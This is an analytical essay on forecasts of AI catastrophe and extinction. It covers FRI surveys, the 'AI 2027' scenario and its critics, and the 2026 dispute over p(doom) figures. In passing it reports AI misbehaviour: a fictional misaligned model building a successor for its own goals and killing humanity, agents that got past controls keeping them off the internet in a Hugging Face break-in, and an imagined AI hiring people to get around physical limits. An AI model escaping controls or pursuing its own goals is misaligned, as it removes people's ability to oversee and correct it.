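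More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%.

### Estimates from 2026

The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so the Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys regularly over three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and policy researchers. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because it had misdescribed a question that asked people to predict how others would judge the future.

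In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe, which it defined as an event directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that the estimate for 2100 depends on the pace of progress. The experts put the risk at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

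In September 2026 the institute also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading AI models. This is the Tetlock project that Harford described. The models search the web and submit probabilities every week. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their first results for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its immediate cause. The probability was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

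These events are close enough to the tournament's definition of a catastrophe for a fair comparison.

| Forecasters | Year | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | | 12% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO's models | 2026 | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute trusts the models mainly because one of them matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That benchmark tests short-term forecasts, and in the tournament, accuracy on those was unrelated to views on long-range risk. The four models also disagreed, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports on 241 models that answered Grace's question about extinction or disempowerment, which has no deadline.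 More reasoning hardly changed their estimates. Models learn from human writing, including writing about surveys like Grace's, so their 10% probably partly reflects human opinion.

AIRO's figures also bear on Thorstad's argument about how long the danger will last. They imply an average risk of about 0.29% a year between 2030 and 2050, and about 0.14% a year over the following half-century. The models' forecasts thus roughly fit a time of perils, but the risk falls only by half, far less than Thorstad says it must for the argument from enormous stakes to work.

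These forecasts are for catastrophe, not extinction. In the tournament, the AI experts thought extinction a quarter as likely as catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it a little under a fifth as likely. If the same fractions hold in 2026, the forecasts from LEAP's experts imply about a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and those from AIRO's models imply 2–3%. Soares's 77% is far above any group estimate from outsiders. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% is higher than most, but it includes disempowerment, and the median AI researcher gives 5% or 10% for extinction or disempowerment. A critic can fairly call near-certainty of doom a fringe opinion among forecasters and AI researchers, but not an estimate of existential risk around 5–10%.

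LEAP's forecasters expect smaller disasters. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while members of the public gave 35%. The forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as the causes. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies an overall chance of roughly one in three by that year.

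## "AI 2027" and the record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction, and some can now be checked. The best known from people close to the rationalist community is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025. It describes the following years almost month by month, with AI becoming superintelligent in 2027.

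Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, put the overall risk at 65% when he answered Carlsmith's questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he broke with OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to write the scenario. His co-authors were Scott Alexander, the superforecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and filled the story with dates and numbers that readers could check. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

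### From automated coding to two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses its own AI to speed up its research. Early in 2026, AI assistance makes its algorithms improve 50% faster than they otherwise would. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace, and in February China steals it. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies. Together they match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed.

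This huge workforce makes algorithms improve only four times as fast, because extra programmers help less and less when other parts of the work are slower. Better algorithms have historically accounted for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest, so "AI 2027" estimates that overall progress roughly doubles. OpenBrain then trains its AI in the skills it still lacks, such as judging which experiments are worth running. Once AI can do all the research, each generation builds a better one, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

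By the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their latest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve its own goals, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the passage in which the AI releases "a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons" in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds AI that its researchers can monitor, and humanity survives.

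The year in the title was the authors' most likely year, not their median. Suppose a builder gives a 25% chance of finishing a job in June, 20% in July, 15% in August and 40% later. June is the most likely month, but the median is August, and the job has a 75% chance of running past June. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an early step in the story, was 2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about this to the website in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings", but they had helped to cause those misunderstandings. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Kokotajlo as predicting AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Anyone who relied on the title and that interview would have thought the group surer of 2027 than it was, so on this point it is fair to accuse the group of speaking out of proportion to its own estimate.

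### titotal's criticism of the timelines model

The scenario came with a computer model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by the computational physicist titotal, works through the model's code. The model starts from the time horizon measured by METR. A horizon of one hour means that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. In early 2025 the horizon was about 15 minutes. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his fellow modeller Nikola Jurkovic assumed a month and a half.

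They each gave roughly a 40% chance to a curve on which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, and another 40% to one on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the accelerating curve, n doublings take:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year.

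| Horizon in 2025 | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

The accelerating curve in "AI 2027" would have delayed the superhuman coder by just eight months if the AI of 2025 had handled only tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second. A Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, which also includes slower curves. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

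titotal found little reason to prefer this curve. METR had only 11 data points, and another curve that fits them about equally well gives a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the accelerating one has already gone to infinity. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with some story about which data points to trust. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. The critic titotal applied that assumption to past years and found it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3–30%. A graph that the authors had shared, which showed new AI systems close to a steep curve, did not come from the model.

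Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. A fuller reply from the AI Futures Project, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, admitted "a few outright errors". Addressing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median of one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, or from 28 months after publication to 55. The AI Futures Project still rejected most of the criticisms. It argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that war games can help people prepare for an invasion of Taiwan even though nobody can predict how the war would go.

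titotal was right that the model was poor evidence for 2027, because a choice of curve with very little support did much of the work. But that isn't evidence for a late date. Five of titotal's six curves reach both modellers' thresholds by 2035.

### The scenario's claims for 2025 and 2026

A forecast can be good even if the model accompanying it is bad, so the scenario's claims about specific dates should be checked separately. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario with what happened in 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) continues the comparison to August 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the revenue figures for September.

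| Date in the scenario | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 74.5% |
| June 2025 | The leading AI company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| Late 2025 | The leading company's revenue runs at $18 billion a year | OpenAI's ran at about $20 billion |
| Late 2025 | The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
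| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research | No sign of it by August |
| Mid-2026 | The leading company is secure against top cybercrime gangs | The authors judge that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short |
| September 2026 | The leading company's revenue runs at $38 billion a year | Anthropic's ran at about $65 billion |

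In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they had raised the estimate to 70–90%. The February figure would have been 75% if they had counted every 2025 prediction equally, but almost half of those predictions were about computing power. They were also assessing their own work, though *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check in autumn 2025, was more favourable and put AI only about a month behind the scenario.

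The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the mistaken graph.

The forecasts in "AI 2027" were least accurate on governments and the public. Its authors call public attention their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise. Some of their forecasts about safety were too optimistic. They expected no chatbot incident in 2025 as extreme as Sydney's unless users provoked it, but xAI's chatbot Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it. Their account of 2026 includes nothing like the July break-in at Hugging Face.

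A single scenario might just have been lucky. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A forum post grading the essay, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four that can't be settled yet.

### Revisions in both directions

After publication, the authors moved their dates later and then earlier again. From the end of 2025, they forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, at which the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI.

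| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The delay came from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents improved faster in spring 2026 than they had expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6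 had impressed him.

A method added in August estimates the date from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed at twice normal and assumed that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months. An automated coder would need 20 times normal speed, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. In the full model, this method gave dates similar to those based on the time horizon and company revenue, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence.

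The confidence lasted less than three months. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

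People who only wanted to frighten the public probably wouldn't have pushed their dates back by years soon after the scenario became famous, so the revisions count against a bias in one direction. They also show that the medians are very imprecise. Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder moved by about two years between winter and August, and the November forecast relies heavily on one report with a wide range. The uncorrected model's date of August 2027 now looks better than the corrected model's, but only by luck, because the errors were unrelated to what METR later found.

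### Who underestimated AI

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

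| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
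| AI solves an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to foresee the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

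Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of believing company hype, so he had something to gain from this verdict. But he reports his own misses, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI. As in the tournament, most of the measures reflect one underlying fact, faster progress. Respondents to a survey cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the best was 81%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

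The recent record counts against critics who say that worried forecasters exaggerate the speed of AI progress. On average, *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred, but people who expected slow progress made larger errors.

### From fast progress to extinction

METR's report is evidence about only part of the scenario. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied AI's effect on AI research, whereas people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually expect the delay to come later, when AI needs data from other fields. The report gives them no reason to change their minds about that. Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings but has become less comfortable with that position, and he thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration.

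Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion into three links. Better AI does more research work, the extra work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure that extra work will keep adding to total effort, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and could run short of it. He therefore treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an explosion, which he calls "far from inevitable".

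Even a superintelligence would cause extinction only if its goals led it to kill people and nobody could stop it. The two endings of "AI 2027" share the same history until the autumn of 2027. Success in predicting 2025 and 2026 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, and can't favour the ending in which everyone dies over the one in which people survive.

Faster progress can still raise an estimate of the risk by a given date. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it does, a 5% chance of causing human extinction by then. Her estimate of the risk by 2030 is 1%. If she raises the 20% to 60% after reading METR's report, her estimate triples to 3%, although she has learned nothing about whether superintelligence would kill people. If she was already sure that it would arrive by 2100, her estimate for the century stays the same, unless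 she thinks an earlier arrival leaves too little time to make it safe.

According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months. That forecast depends on assumptions about alignment and security that measurements of research speed cannot establish.

### Whether the scenario is a forecast or a plan

Recht gives another reason not to be impressed by the scenario's record. He calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". In his account, such scenarios collect what engineers, executives and investors want to build, and companies with trillions of dollars then build it. Predicting the result takes no more foresight than predicting a building from an architect's drawings.

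If he is right, "AI 2027" should be most accurate about outcomes that companies can buy, and it largely is. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, whereas the Chinese government and the public did not behave as the scenario predicted. Todd's results also fit, because a forecaster who copied the company leaders' dates and allowed for some delay would have done well.

Other evidence fits less well. AI companies competed for high scores on SWE-bench Verified but fell short of the scenario's 85%, so wanting and funding a result don't guarantee it. The forecasters also disagreed with the companies. Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their own timelines in 2025.

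The best test is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT and about a year before OpenAI hired him. Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that someone who didn't check the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". This isn't a clean test, because Alexander is Kokotajlo's co-author and OpenAI was already building larger models in 2021. But Kokotajlo could not have copied a spending plan on today's scale, because none existed.

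Judging which plans will succeed is also a large part of forecasting. Superforecasters could read the same speeches as Kokotajlo but gave them too little weight. A charge that someone's estimates are too high is a charge about their accuracy, whether or not the information came from a company's plans.

Recht's argument is much stronger against treating the scenario's forecasting record as support for the catastrophe. He says technologists want a machine god to rule the Earth, even if it kills everyone, but he cites no company plan for human extinction. Companies pay people to make AI more capable, and the scenario's correct predictions were mostly about that progress. Nobody is paying for the "race" ending, in which AI kills humanity, so the fact that the companies' plans have succeeded gives no reason to expect it.

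If AI improves because companies choose to spend money on it, they can also choose to stop, or governments can make them. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

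## The September 2026 dispute over a "more than 10%" chance of extinction

Two months before Lifland and colleagues called for a pause, two posts on X brought p(doom), previously insiders' jargon, to television news. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped.

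Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about later systems that improve themselves.

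Others soon repeated the estimate inaccurately. Several reports credited it to Coxon, and one critic moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030. A 10% risk is about 1% a year when spread over ten years and about 2.6% a year over four, so the wrong date more than doubled the implied annual risk.

### What the critics objected to

Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, thought the two researchers had behaved irresponsibly. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) confesses that as a student he and some friends pranked a packed computer room by saying that a virus was spreading through the machines. People pulled out cables and lost their work, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they admitted the truth. He argues that fear of AI spreads in the same way, faster than any evidence, until people treat the number of frightened experts as a kind of evidence.

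That can happen, but it doesn't show that the first frightened expert was wrong. Cantrill's other argument might, which is that engineering requires action in the physical world, robots can't yet do most of it, and AI controls only the machines that people let it control. This objection is more useful because it is about AI and people can check it. Soares had already described how an AI could get around this limit by hiring people over the internet to do its laboratory work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also got past controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet, so human permission is a weaker barrier than Cantrill suggests. Still, killing eight billion people would take far more than breaking into a company's servers, and Cantrill is right that Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would work.

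Cantrill ends with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The maxim is consistent with Bayes' theorem, since someone who starts at a probability of one in a million needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 110,000 to reach 10%, while someone who starts at 2% needs a ratio of only 5.4. But it doesn't help either person decide how extraordinary the claim was to begin with.

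Jake Gold, a software engineer, objected to the number more than to the warning. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) says that when people hear "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's job title, they assume an expert calculated it from data. Epidemiologists arguing about Covid-19 could draw on earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms, whereas Hubinger had less than a decade of professional experience, in a field that has never predicted an extinction. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he wants researchers to warn the public in words.

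Describing a risk in words instead of numbers can hide disagreement about how likely it is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If Hubinger had written "a serious risk", readers who feared the worst and readers who thought he was mildly concerned could both have taken it as confirmation. He could, however, have explained how he got to 10%, and he didn't.

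In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She lists figures from Sam Altman's "above zero" to Yudkowsky's "above 95%", and says that averaging baseless numbers just gives one baseless number. This is true if everyone shares the same bias, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. She also suspects that talk of extinction benefits the AI companies by distracting people from present harms, such as deepfake fraud, but offers no evidence that people who worry about extinction worry less about present harms. An AI company also seems unlikely to benefit when a senior employee announces, just before it sells shares to the public, that it has no plan for its most dangerous product.

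Tim Harford's complaint would apply even to an accurate number. He retells a story about a mainframe-era computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have built the wrong machines. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of extinction was 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard its power stations, its biology laboratories or the AI companies' own computers.

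### Hinton's two remarks

The day after the posts, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also said in the interview that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. It is hard to see how Hinton knows that 1% is too low if nobody can give a sensible estimate. He may have meant that the evidence rules out the lowest figures without supporting a particular higher one, much as someone who can't guess a stranger's age can still see that he isn't a child. A wide range would have expressed this better than a single number.

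Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia and has a great deal to lose from a slowdown, called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. Hinton answered him in October. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he said that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

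Hinton's car comparison, though, works only if the 10% is meant as an actual probability and not just as a way of saying "this is serious". People get into cars every day knowing a fatal crash is possible, because the chance on any one journey is tiny. They would refuse Hinton's car only because the chance is as high as 10%.

### Three places a probability can come from

Two years earlier, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the fullest case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to somebody who doubts it, and find only three ways.

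One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which set of similar drivers it uses, which is good enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so a forecaster had to compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

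A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a well-supported theory. Sherlock Holmes could once put his chance of catching a suspect at two in three because he had worked out the man's plan and knew which hiding places were left. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids in a similar way. They have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extend the pattern to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume a machine needs about as much computing as a human brain. Their assumptions are much less well supported, and they address only when powerful AI might arrive, not what it would do.

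That leaves judgement. Good judges often can't explain how they reach their answers, so other people trust them because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor say a good record doesn't justify trusting even the best forecasters about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, high estimates among the AI experts were at least a hundred times the low ones among superforecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the written reasons resembled the speculation anyone might offer. A forecaster's superb record on elections would be no reason to believe him if he predicted that aliens would land within a year.

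### Whether anyone can catch an inflated 1%

They add a mathematical reason to distrust track records. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. She is the worse forecaster, but their scores would hardly ever show it.

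Call her minimum ε, which is 0.01. Only a share ε of events falls below it. On those events her Brier score is worse by about ε², so her average over all events is worse by roughly ε³, or one in a million. Luck moves the average score over N events by about √(0.1/N). For luck to matter less than her error:

√(0.1/N) < ε³, so N > 0.1/ε⁶ = 10¹¹

Being 95% sure of ranking the two correctly requires even more events, around a trillion. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it takes about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers.

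But the totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, the same surprises affect both and most of the luck cancels out, so about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question is about a rare event, about 1,000 would be enough. Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, when the real chance of each is one in a million. If she were right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would happen, but almost certainly none will.

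A tournament could therefore show who inflates small probabilities in general, but it couldn't show that someone who is careful about floods and bank failures is also careful about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's case mostly depends on this same problem of the missing reference class.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% takes an infinite penalty if the event happens, whereas one who says 1% loses almost nothing if it doesn't. An unsure forecaster does best by reporting the average of the values she considers possible. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in ten million, she should say 5%, even though she sees a 50% chance that there is practically no danger. That is the right figure for deciding whether to buy insurance, as the example of the three dangers showed for Bates's simulation,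 though it may look inflated.

### What governments may do with a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities of one-off events, though they have no objection in principle to assigning such probabilities or to companies using them privately. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. An official who banned the free release of AI models would have to justify the ban to the people who lose by it, and in their view "a forecaster felt that it was 10%" does not justify it.

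Officials may not understand the numbers either. While chairing the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which leave politicians with only a vague fear. They want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

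The principle about freedom is attractive, but it can also be used against the companies. Coxon complained that private firms are risking everyone's life and should not make that decision alone. A person who might die can reasonably reject a company's belief that its product is safe, just as the company can reject her belief that it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, but someone who sees building superintelligence as an imposition on others would place it on the builders. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about who owes whom a justification.

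### The Popperian objection

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper go further and say that some futures are unknowable in principle. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict future discoveries, because predicting one would mean already knowing it. He concluded that the long-run course of history is unpredictable too. The physicist David Deutsch built on this by distinguishing prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet.

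Whether AI kills everyone depends heavily on discoveries that haven't been made, including how to align a superintelligence. Hubinger acknowledged this when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan. A Popperian would call his estimate of more than 10% a prophecy about whether someone will come up with a plan in time.

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who present a podcast on Popper's ideas, add that invented numbers distract people from explanations. A measured figure and an invented one look identical in a spreadsheet, and people start arguing over whether the risk is 5% or 10% when they should be criticising the account of how AI would come to kill anyone. Hubinger's post is a good example, since nearly all the public argument was about his number. The criticism applies less well to Carlsmith's report, because he attached his numbers to six premises and critics could use them to decide which premises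 to attack.

Popper's argument rules out foreseeing the content of a discovery, but people may still be able to foresee roughly when it will be made. Nobody in July 2025 could have written down the mathematics that AI produced a year later, but Eric Schmidt foresaw that AI would soon produce it. It might be harder to foresee when alignment will be solved, because there is no long series of benchmark results to extend. If nobody can know whether the solution will come in time, a confident forecast that it will is also a prophecy.

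### Replies from the other side

Scott Alexander made this last point in 2023 in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that the consequences of AI were radically uncertain and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander used the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting a gigantic alien starship on its way to Earth, and said that nobody would relax just because there was no data on such visits.

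Narayanan and Kapoor also use aliens as an example. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would rightly ask for evidence before taking notice. In Alexander's example, astronomers can see the alien ship. How well his comparison fits depends on whether today's AI is like that approaching ship or is something that may never turn into a superintelligence. The speed of progress in 2026 makes the comparison fit better than it did in 2023, but it still doesn't support any particular probability. Someone who goes from "we can't know" to "so it's at least 10%" commits the fallacy Alexander describes, in reverse.

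The forecaster Molly Hickman has defended the use of forecasts in policy. Officials who refuse to consider a probability still have to decide, and their decision will make sense at some probabilities and not at others. If they skip a cheap precaution, they are acting as though the risk were very small, and it is better to state that assumption openly so that people can dispute it.

Aryeh Englander, who works on AI risk, argues that uncertainty weakens claims that the risk is low as well as claims that it is high, and that policymakers need to know only whether the risk exceeds a threshold. The first point applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, for which they have neither past cases nor a tested theory. A reader asked in the comments how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

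The second part takes some arithmetic. A precaution is worth its cost C if p × f × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of the disaster, f is the share of the risk the precaution removes, and L is the loss. The threshold is therefore:

p = C / (f × L)

Suppose a government will spend $1 million to save a life. With 8.3 billion people alive, L is $8.3 quadrillion. Testing that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1 in 83,000. Hubinger's estimate and the median superforecaster's 0.38% in the 2022 tournament are both far above that, so a government deciding only about testing can ignore their disagreement. A slowdown that costs $10 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1.2%, which is higher than the superforecasters' figure but well below Hubinger's.

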